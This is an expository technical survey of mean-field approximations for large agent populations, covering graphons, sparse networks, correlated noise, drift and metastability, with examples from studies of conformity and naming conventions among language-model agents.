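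Suppose each vehicle is in the city centre with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The share of taxis in the centre then has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the share of vans has a standard deviation of 0.1. Van drivers who avoid the centre when most other vans are there respond to the noisier share. The vans hardly affect drivers who respond only to traffic, because 25 vehicles add little to it. Adding 10,000 taxis lowers the first sum only from 0.21 to 0.207, while adding 75 vans lowers it to 0.11.

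Rewriting a response to the van share as a response to the joint distribution makes it much steeper. One van is 1/25 of the vans but 1/10,025 of the fleet, so the Lipschitz constant can grow by a factor of 401. The second formula then gives 4.2 instead of 0.21. Mondal and colleagues analyse the two cases separately because such conversions generally give loose bounds.

Neither formula is useful if there are too many classes. With 10,000 agents in 100 equal classes, the sums are 10 and 0.1. If every agent has its own class, the sums are N and 1, so neither shrinks as the population grows.

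### Agents that are all different

*Approximately Optimal Distributed Controls for High-Dimensional Stochastic Systems with Pairwise Interaction* (Devey, 2025) does not use a limit model. The motivating problem is coordinating many flexible appliances on an electricity grid. Each of N agents steers a noisy state, and the agents share a cost that depends on their effort, their final states and the differences between their controls. Every pair of agents may have its own cost function.

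Devey compares a planner whose agents react to everyone's state with one whose agents each see only their own. For smooth, convex costs, limiting agents to their own state raises the planner's cost by at most M/√N, where M does not depend on N. The main condition is that the mixed second derivatives of the final cost, which measure how strongly two agents' final states interact, are at most K/N² for some constant K.

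The starting states must also satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any function by a constant c times its mean squared slope. This inequality shows why the other agents' states matter so little. Each agent has a weight of 1/N in the cost, so we multiply its marginal cost by N to put it on the agent's own scale. A unit change in another agent's state then alters it by at most K/N. With N such influences, its variance is at most

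c · N · (K/N)² = cK²/N.

Other agents' states therefore change an agent's incentives by only about 1/√N. The calculation sums the squared influences, which need not be equal, but each must be small. If an agent interacts with only k others, each with strength K/k, the same calculation gives cK²/k, which does not depend on N.

### When each agent has k neighbours

Suppose an agent responds to the share of its k neighbours that picked option 1. If each neighbour picks option 1 independently with probability 1/2, this share has a standard deviation of 1/(2√k). With four neighbours, the standard deviation is 0.25, however large the population is.

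A forecast for the whole population can still be accurate despite this noise. If every agent has k neighbours and conformists respond to their neighbours instead of the population, the neighbourhood shares average to the population share. Because the conformity rule is linear, the expected population share follows the same map as before, and the actual share still fluctuates by order 1/√N.

A curved rule gives a different result. Suppose each agent picks option 1 with a probability equal to the square of its neighbourhood share. From independent picks with probability x, the mean-field model predicts x², but the expected share is

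x² + x(1 − x)/k.

For x = 1/2 and four neighbours, the forecast is 0.25 and the true value is 0.3125. Adding more agents does not reduce this difference, but increasing the number of neighbours to 100 reduces it to 0.0025.

The population average can still be predictable. If agents start independently and follow a fixed local rule, an agent's state after t steps depends only on the starting states and noise within t links. Two agents more than 2t links apart are therefore independent. If no agent has more than B agents within 2t links, including itself, the share of agents in any given state has a variance of at most B/(4N). On a ring, B is 4t + 1, so with 10,000 agents the standard deviation after five steps is at most 0.023. For a fixed time and a bounded number of neighbours, the average still fluctuates by order 1/√N around its expected value, but the distribution of states alone no longer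 determines that value.

### Dense networks and graphons

If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to N, neighbourhood shares do converge. The limit of such a network is a graphon, a symmetric function G(u, v) with values between 0 and 1. Each agent has a label between 0 and 1, and G(u, v) is the strength of the connection between agents labelled u and v.

In the model of Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, each label u has its own state distribution μ^u_t and its own policy π^u_t, which assigns one action to each state. Agents with label u respond to the weighted average

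Z^u_t = ∫ G(u, v) Σ_x φ(x, π^v_t(x)) μ^v_t(x) dv,

where φ is a function of another agent's state and action. In equilibrium, the policy of almost every label is optimal against its own Z^u, and together the policies produce these averages. Amini and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists, and that it is unique under monotonicity or contraction conditions.

Suppose two communities of equal size have links between 80% of pairs inside a community and 20% of pairs across. If 70% of community A and 30% of community B picked option 1, the average neighbourhood share is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% in A and 38% in B. With 1,000 agents in total, each has about 500 neighbours, and its neighbourhood share fluctuates by about 2 percentage points. With 100,000 agents the fluctuation is about 0.2 points, so it again shrinks as 1/√N.

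Convergence to a graphon needs a suitable distance. In a random network any two agents either have a link or don't, so individual entries of the link table never approach 0.8. What does converge is the number of links between large groups. The cut norm of the difference between two networks,

max over groups A, B of |∫_{A×B} (G − G′) du dv|,

measures the largest such discrepancy. If it is ε, and φ lies between −1 and 1, replacing one network by the other changes the agents' weighted averages by at most 4ε on average.

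Computing every neighbourhood average is slow in a large dense network. In *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead draws a fresh sample of κ neighbours at every step, with probabilities proportional to connection strength. Uniform sampling would waste most draws. For example, if only 1% of the population affects an agent, a uniform sample of 100 contains one relevant neighbour on average.

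The loss in return is of order 1/√κ, up to logarithms, for any population size. In a simulated robot warehouse, returns rose steadily with κ. The guarantee is weak, however. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and the smallest Lipschitz constant the theorem allows, the largest possible loss is 20, and the bound falls below that only when κ exceeds about 1,650.

### Sparse networks

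If agents keep an average of four neighbours as N grows, the fraction of possible links that exist goes to zero, so the graphon becomes zero everywhere. Researchers have extended graphons to sparser networks, but these extensions still require the average number of neighbours to grow without limit, as *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2025) points out.

The replacement is local weak convergence. The networks converge in this sense if, for every r, the distribution of the network within r links of a randomly chosen agent converges. For example, if any two of N agents are linked with probability 4/N, the number of neighbours approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 4, and about 2% of agents have no neighbours.

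Many real networks are more uneven. Fabian and colleagues consider a power law in which the probability of having k neighbours is proportional to k^(−2.5). Three quarters of agents then have a single neighbour, and 96% have at most five. The other 4% still matter, because a randomly chosen link leads to one of them about a third of the time.

Fabian and colleagues therefore keep a separate state distribution for each number of neighbours up to a threshold, and one distribution for all agents above it. Agents above the threshold have enough neighbours for an average to work. For the others, the model enumerates the possible neighbourhoods. The method outperformed earlier graphon-based ones in many tests on artificial and real networks. Fabian and colleagues prove convergence for a fixed policy but give no rate.

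*Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (Schmidt and Cui, 2026) replaces the distribution over states with a distribution over neighbourhoods, each of which records the links around an agent and the states of everyone in it. Unlike the distribution over states, this one determines its own future. Because influence travels one link per step, a planner with h steps left needs neighbourhoods only up to radius h. Even these can be large: if everyone has four neighbours and there are no loops, 485 agents lie within five links. Using only neighbourhoods of radius r reduces performance by at most order λ^r, where λ depends on the number of neighbours and the strength of their influence, so the bound is useful only if λ is below 1.

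Schmidt and Cui built a test in which the state distribution isn't enough to choose the best plan. Sixty people are linked in 20 separate triangles, and five are infected, either in a few triangles or scattered over many. A penalty applies if too many triangles end up with several infections. The best plan is to vaccinate around scattered infections and leave concentrated ones alone, but the infected share is 5/60 in both cases. The method of Fabian and colleagues uses only population statistics and numbers of neighbours, so it had to treat the two cases alike. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, learned to tell them apart. The test was designed to require this distinction, so it doesn't indicate how often the distinction matters in real epidemics.

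### Learning a summary of the population

Labels and neighbourhoods make the population distribution larger, and it may already have been too large to estimate. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, from September 2026, assumes that rewards and transitions depend on the population only through a few averages,

m = Σ_{x,a} ν(x, a) f(x, a),

where ν is the joint distribution of states and actions. The function f is unknown, and the algorithm has to learn it from recorded data.

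The experiment is a one-step routing game. Each agent travels from one of five origins to one of five destinations, choosing one of four nodes in each of two layers in between. This gives 400 combinations of trip and route, but travel times depend only on the traffic on 56 links. Each record contains one agent's choice and reward, with a snapshot of other agents' choices. In a snapshot of 1,024 agents, a combination with 1/400 of the traffic appears 2.6 times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A link with 1/20 of the traffic appears 51 times on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so its relative error is much smaller.

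The learned model passes each sampled agent through a neural network and then averages the outputs. An alternative model averages the raw descriptions of the agents first, which loses information. For example, if half the agents start at origin 1 and half use node 1, the link between origin 1 and node 1 may carry half of all traffic or none, depending on whether these are the same agents.

With 200,000 recorded choices and snapshots of 1,024 agents, the learned summary predicted rewards better than the raw average and produced less exploitable policies. It did nearly as well as a model given the true link loads and, on average, better than a network of almost the same size given all 400 shares. The full distribution contains more information, but it was harder to learn from with the same data and training budget.

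The game has only one step, so the experiment did not test whether a summary can predict how a population evolves. Over several steps, the current summary isn't enough to determine an action's value, because two policies can produce the same traffic now and different traffic later. The theory covers several steps, but its algorithm is too slow to run. Its exploitability bound includes a term of order 1/√n for snapshots of n agents, and adding more choices to the data does not remove this term.

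### Correlated agents

So far the agents' individual noise has been independent. Now suppose that the choices of N agents each have variance σ² and that any two have correlation ρ. The covariance of two agents is then ρσ², and the earlier formula for the variance of a population average becomes

σ² (1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)).

For positive ρ, this never falls below ρσ². The table shows how many independent agents would have an equally variable average.

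| Correlation ρ | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |

With a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.1, the average over a thousand agents fluctuates about as much as the average over ten independent ones. If each agent picks option 1 half the time, the share picking it has a standard deviation of 0.159, compared with 0.016 if they chose independently. Such a correlation is easy to miss when looking at two agents, since distinguishing it from zero takes around 400 joint observations.

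Interaction alone usually interferes less with averaging than shared randomness does, because the correlation from interaction shrinks like 1/N, while the correlation from randomness shared by all agents does not depend on N. For two of the 100 conformists, the correlation from interaction is 0.0025.

As with the surges in the infection model, the solution is to condition on the shared source of randomness. Suppose a common shock sets every agent's probability of picking option 1 to either 0.658 or 0.342, each equally likely, which gives ρ = 0.1. Given the shock, the agents are independent, and the share of 1,000 agents picking option 1 fluctuates by only 0.015 around the probability set by the shock.

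By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable population behaves as if a shared random quantity were drawn first and the agents then acted independently given that quantity. A forecaster can condition on this quantity only if they know it before the outcome. Carmona and Laurière list each agent's knowledge of the common shocks among the things a model must specify.

If nobody observes the shock directly, a sample of agents may reveal it. In the example, the choices of 100 agents give the current probability to within about 0.05, enough to distinguish 0.658 from 0.342 almost every time. The estimate helps only if the shock lasts long enough for the planner to use it.

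### Copies of one model

The shared source can be harder to detect when the agents are programs that run on copies of one AI model. Suppose an accident of training determines whether all copies pick option 1 with probability 0.658 or 0.342. If it is 0.658, repeated runs of 1,000 copies give shares of about 0.658 ± 0.015. The accident is the same in every run, so it adds no variation between runs that would reveal common noise. A forecast of 0.5, the average over possible training outcomes, is still off by about 0.158, and adding more copies doesn't improve it.

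Running the copies shows their shared tendency in the situations tested, but they may share a different tendency in a new situation. Agreement among copies also doesn't show that they are right. Suppose each copy answers 10% of questions incorrectly. If the errors are independent, the majority of 1,000 copies is almost never wrong. If all copies fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy.

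Using several models reduces fluctuations more than adding copies of one model. Suppose choices have a correlation of 0.1 between copies of the same model and none between different models. Ten models with 100 copies each then average out as well as about 92 independent agents, while 1,000 copies of one model average out only as well as about ten. The gain is smaller if the models share some tendencies because their training data is similar.

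## When fluctuations decide the outcome

Even among identical agents with independent noise, a deviation of order 1/√N can grow until it determines what the whole population does. The limit model leaves out this deviation, so it can't predict the result.

### Neutral drift

Gast and Gaujal's example is the conformity example with a = 1, where each agent copies the last pick of a randomly chosen agent. In the mean-field limit, the share of agents picking each option never changes, but in a finite population random changes accumulate until all agents pick the same option. Population geneticists call this neutral drift, because neither option has an advantage.

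The size of the drift follows from the disagreement 2x(1 − x), where x is the share at option 1. This is the chance that two random draws differ. At the next step, both draws hit the same agent with probability 1/N. Otherwise they hit two agents who copied independently, and these differ with probability 2x(1 − x). The expected disagreement therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N per step. For a population that starts from an exactly even split, this gives

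Var_t = ¼(1 − (1 − 1/N)^t).

With 100 agents, the standard deviation of the share is 0.155 after 10 steps and 0.398 after 100. It approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the population becomes unanimous. From an even split, unanimity takes about 1.4N steps on average, or 139 steps for 100 agents. It is permanent because no agent is left to copy the other option from. The expected share stays at its starting value, so an option that starts with 60% of the agents wins in 60% of runs.

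This doesn't contradict convergence in L2 at fixed t, because the variance at fixed t still goes to zero as N grows. The table shows the RMS error of the limit's prediction.

| N | after 10 steps | after 100 steps | after N steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.155 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.398 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0050 | 0.398 |

The errors in the first two columns shrink at the usual 1/√N rate. In the last column, the number of steps grows with the population, and adding agents doesn't reduce the error.

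A nearly neutral population can also drift like this. With a = 0.99, the share has a long-run standard deviation of 0.29 for 100 agents and 0.035 for 10,000. The weak pull towards an even split keeps the share close to one half only when N is well above 1/(1 − a²), which is about 50 here.

A slight advantage for one option also matters more in large populations. Suppose agents pick option 1 with probability x + s·x(1 − x), where s is small. In the limit, option 1 takes over for any positive s. In a finite population that starts from an even split, it wins with probability of about

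1/(1 + e^(−Ns)).

For s = 0.01, this probability is 52% with 8 agents, so the outcome is mostly chance. It rises to 73% with 100 agents and 99.97% with 800, where the advantage almost always decides the outcome.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found a similar transition among language models. Copies of GPT-4o met in random pairs, and one told the other whether it called an object "Dog" or "Cat". There was no reward and no correct answer. With 8 agents, the winning name varied from run to run. With 800, "Cat" won consistently, because the model had a slight bias towards it.

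Tanaka explains the drift with a simple model in which each agent holds a probability for every name. The speaker draws one name from its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction η of the way towards that name. The drift arises because the speaker transmits only a single name. If speakers transmitted their full probabilities instead, a population that started with equal probabilities for all names would never move.

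As long as the agents' beliefs stay similar, the drift takes on the order of N/η² rounds, where a round is N conversations. For 100 agents and η = 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds. Messages with k independently drawn names slow the drift by a factor of k. A systematic preference, by contrast, shifts beliefs at a speed proportional to η, so smaller learning steps weaken the drift relative to the preference.

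### Deviations that multiply

Drift is slow because deviations only add up. If the dynamics multiply them instead, the mean-field limit can become inaccurate within a few steps. Yardim and colleagues built a game that shows how badly this can affect a limit equilibrium.

The game has six states and two actions, A and B. At even steps every agent is on the left or on the right and chooses an action. At odd steps it is in one of four intermediate states, which record its side and its action, and it collects a reward. All agents then move to the left with the same probability, which depends on the share x that came from there:

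½ + 8(x − ½), or 0 or 1 if this formula gives a value outside that range.

The actions don't influence these moves. In the limit, half of the agents start on each side and the split stays even. In a finite population, each agent starts on a random side, so one side typically has a surplus of about 1/(2√N). This surplus grows about eightfold every two steps. The table shows how a typical surplus on the left changes over time, ignoring the smaller noise of later steps.

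| Population | Step 0 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents | 50.5% | 54% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 agents | 50.05% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 75.6% | 100% |
| Limit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Having a hundred times as many agents delays the crowding by only about two steps. Once all agents are on one side, they stay there.

Under the game's rewards, this puts anyone who follows the limit policy at a disadvantage. Action A gives a reward equal to the share of agents on one's own side, and B gives the share on the other side, both divided by the larger of the two shares. With an even split, both actions give 1. A small extra reward for the less popular action makes a coin toss between A and B the only equilibrium of the limit. But when everyone is on the same side, A gives 1 and B gives 0. An agent who always chooses A then gets about ½ more at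 every odd step than those who still toss coins. With 10,000 agents and 100 steps, the total gain is typically more than 20, and the highest possible return is about 50.

Exploitability, the most that one agent can gain by deviating alone, therefore grows in proportion to the horizon H. Yardim and colleagues prove that this happens in their game unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about a billion for H = 30. The error recursion had already given an upper bound that grows exponentially with the horizon, and this game shows that no better proof could remove that growth for all Lipschitz games. With steeper transitions, whose Lipschitz constant is L, the required number of agents can grow almost as fast as L^H.

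The explicit constants in the proof are far too loose to show how early the problem starts. For 10,000 agents, the proof gives an upper bound of 52 steps on the expected time until all agents are on one side, but this typically takes about six. The resulting lower bound on exploitability is positive only for horizons above about 109 steps.

A simple policy works well in the finite game. If everyone always chooses A, nobody can gain much by deviating after the crowding, and the exploitability per step is only of order (log N)/H. The limit model doesn't lead to this policy because the crowding never occurs in it.

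For stationary equilibria with discount factor γ, a modified version of the game gives an exploitability of at least order

N^(−log₂(1/γ)) for γ > 1/√2.

In the proof, a deviation of order 1/√N at least doubles every two steps, so it needs at most about log₂ N steps to reach order 1. The discounting has by then reduced the weight of a reward to γ^(log₂ N), which is the expression above. At γ = 1/√2, the exponent is −½, the usual rate. At γ = 0.99, the bound is N^(−0.0145). It falls by only 12.5% between 100 agents and a million, while 1/√N falls by 99%. Halving it takes about 6 × 10^20 times as many agents. (One small reward term in the construction shrinks as N grows, so strictly speaking each population size has its own game.)

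Two added assumptions rule out such examples. The first is that the transitions don't depend on the population, so old errors can't grow. Many algorithms for finite-horizon games rely on this assumption. The second, which is sufficient for stationary equilibria, is that the population map doesn't increase distances under any policy. Conditions on the rewards alone, such as monotonicity, can't prevent the crowding, because the agents crowd together whatever policy they follow.

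Neither assumption is necessary, since errors in the infection model eventually fade although it violates both.

### Several stable states

Strong conformity violates both assumptions too, and there the deviations decide between lasting outcomes. Let d = 2x − 1 be the lead of option 1, which runs from −1 to 1, and let each agent pick option 1 with probability

½[1 + tanh(βd)].

The function tanh is nearly equal to its argument close to zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Near an even split, the rule therefore reduces to the conformity example with a = β, but β can exceed 1 because the response levels off. The same rule appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where the agents are atoms that align with each other.

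In the mean-field limit, the lead follows d_{t+1} = tanh(βd_t). For β up to 1, the lead always approaches zero. For β above 1, an even split is unstable and there are two stable states, one favoring each option. With β = 1.2, option 1 has a share of 83% in one stable state and 17% in the other.

At β = 1, the critical point, an even split is still stable, but only weakly. Since tanh(d) is about d − d³/3, a lead d shrinks by only about d³/3 per step and takes about 3/d² steps to fade. Over that time, individual noise adds a variance of 1/N per step, or 3/(d²N) in total, which is comparable to d² when d⁴ is of order 1/N. A typical lead is therefore of order N^(−1/4) and lasts for about √N steps.

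The table shows the long-run RMS error of the prediction that the population splits evenly.

| β | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.0058 | 0.00058 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At the critical point, a tenfold gain in accuracy takes 10,000 times as many agents, rather than 100 times as many. The fluctuations also don't become Gaussian as N grows. For large N, the long-run density of the lead d is proportional to e^(−Nd⁴/6), which has a flatter top and thinner tails than a Gaussian.

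According to *Critical stationary fluctuations in reaction–diffusion processes* (2026), mathematicians first derived such limits for oscillators that have two preferred positions and attract each other. Donald Dawson analysed this model in 1983. *A simple mean field model for social interactions* (2009) contains a version for people who influence each other's choices. It has the same N^(−1/4) fluctuations and √N time scale, and its limit is also non-Gaussian.

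The time it takes for a population's starting state to stop mattering also changes at the critical point. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (Levin, Luczak and Peres, 2007) studies a population in which randomly chosen agents apply the tanh rule one at a time. A round is N updates. For β below 1, the population settles into its long-run behaviour after about (log N)/(2(1 − β)) rounds, which for 10,000 agents is 9 rounds at β = 0.5 and 46 at β = 0.9. At β = 1 it takes on the order of √N rounds. Above 1, the time grows at least exponentially with N, because the population must cross from one stable state to the other. If we prevent the crossing, the time is again on the order of log N rounds.

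Suppose a population with β = 1.2 starts from an even split. A chance lead multiplies, as it does in the side-of-the-road game. Here it grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step, and with 10,000 agents it becomes large after about 25 steps. Each option is equally likely to end up in the majority.

The new majority then lasts a very long time. By a rough calculation for β = 1.2, the majority changes sides after an average of about 3,000 steps with 100 agents, 400,000 with 200 and 10^22 with 1,000. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning that it is stable in the limit model but a finite population eventually leaves it.

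For interacting particles with several stable states, *Long-time propagation of chaos and exit times for metastable mean-field particle systems* (2025) proves that the mean-field limit remains accurate near one of these states for a time that grows exponentially with N. The standard argument lets errors grow exponentially in time, so it guarantees accuracy only up to times of order log N. The paper also proves that, for large N, the time at which the population leaves the state is approximately exponentially distributed, so a population that has already stayed for a long time is no closer to leaving.

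Before the population has chosen a side, a forecaster can use the limit model only to identify the possible outcomes. Afterwards, the forecaster can restart the model from the observed distribution, and the forecast stays accurate for as long as anyone is likely to need it.

### Conventions among language models

For groups of AI agents that adapt to each other, it matters in practice whether noise or the limit dynamics determine the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this question with a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each choose one of two words. Both receive 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and all agents in a population use the same language model.

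Running thousands of language-model agents would be expensive, so Flint and colleagues tabulated how likely each model was to choose each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. They simulated the populations from these tables, after checking that the simulations agreed closely with direct runs of the models. The study covers four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven word pairs, such as "tall" and "short".

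In small groups, early fluctuations determine which word the group agrees on, because a word that gains a chance lead enters most agents' memories within a few rounds. As groups grow, these fluctuations become too weak to decide the outcome, and one of the two words wins more and more often. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% over four increasing population sizes.

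Above a threshold size, every simulated run that reached agreement ended with the same word, though rare exceptions remain possible. The threshold was as low as 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

The limit model tracks the share of agents with each memory. Universal agreement on either word is a resting point. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the eventual winner's resting point is stable, or both are. If both are stable, the path the limit model takes from empty memories determines which word wins.

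The thresholds may vary so widely because the limit path passes closer to the boundary between the two outcomes in some cases than in others. If it passes at a distance δ, fluctuations of order 1/√N will rarely carry a population across the boundary once N is well above 1/δ². A distance of 0.01 would then correspond to a threshold of about 10,000 agents.

A large population doesn't always settle on the word that a single agent prefers. A single Llama agent initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across all four models, yet populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his". Testing one agent, or a group of fixed size, therefore doesn't show what a larger population will do.

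Large Llama populations often failed to agree on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", and the limit model also has mixed states in these cases. The study doesn't cover populations that combine several models, choices among more than two words, or agents who meet only a few neighbours.

### A magnet model fitted to nine language models

In the naming game, agents learn about the population from a few encounters. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), agents instead saw everyone else's current opinion. At each step, one of 50 agents received a shuffled list of the other 49 opinions and stated which of two opinions it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and didn't see its own previous opinion.

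De Marzo and colleagues tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few as harmless as "cats" and "dogs". For almost all combinations, the probability of choosing the first opinion fitted the Curie–Weiss curve

½[1 + tanh(β(d + h))],

where d is the lead of the first opinion and h is the model's own bias towards it. A population can remain in a majority against its own bias if β is above 1 and |h| is below

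√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This limit on the bias is 0.05 for β = 1.2 and 0.27 for β = 2, so stronger conformity can hold out against a stronger bias.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. One Gemma pair that met it was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, the population always moved to the first opinion. When only 30% of them supported it at the start, some runs ended with the second opinion, and at 10% nearly all did. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", which didn't meet the condition, the population always moved to renewable energy.

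To test the condition, De Marzo and colleagues chose 20 opinion pairs per model and ran each pair ten times, starting 95% of the agents on the side the model is biased against. The formula distinguished the pairs for which the population stayed on that side from those for which it returned to the favored one. This is good evidence for the limit model, because the test was on whole populations and the fitted curve describes only single answers.

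The main experiments have only 50 agents, however, and these states are metastable. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the expected time until the population leaves the state has an exponential factor of about e^(0.16N). This factor is a few thousand for 50 agents and about 10^34 for 500. Closer to the boundary, the exponent is smaller, and a group of 50 may soon return to the side that its bias favours.

The fitted values also depend on the wording of the prompt. Across five wordings, the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough to move some opinion pairs across the boundary. The 60% and 30% figures therefore describe these models under one prompt and for one set of topics. Populations with several stable states can also be manipulated deliberately. De Marzo and colleagues found that a committed minority can move such a population from one state to another, as did Flint, Aiello and colleagues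 (2026) in *Indirect tipping*.

Larger groups of language models can behave differently from smaller ones for a reason unrelated to fluctuations. De Marzo, Castellano and García earlier reported a critical group size above which such agents no longer reach consensus. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) shows that the tanh rule with a fixed β can't produce a critical size, because the limit has a consensus state if and only if β exceeds 1. A critical size appears only if β falls below 1 as the group grows, which the paper attributes to how models turn a long list of opinions into an impression of the majority.

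In later experiments, De Marzo and colleagues measured the response curves of three models for groups of 20 to 500 agents. As group size increased, β stayed about the same or rose, while the bias tended to fall. Either way, adding agents changes the rule each one follows, but the mean-field limit assumes this rule stays the same as N grows. A forecast for 10,000 such agents therefore needs a response curve measured with lists of about that length.
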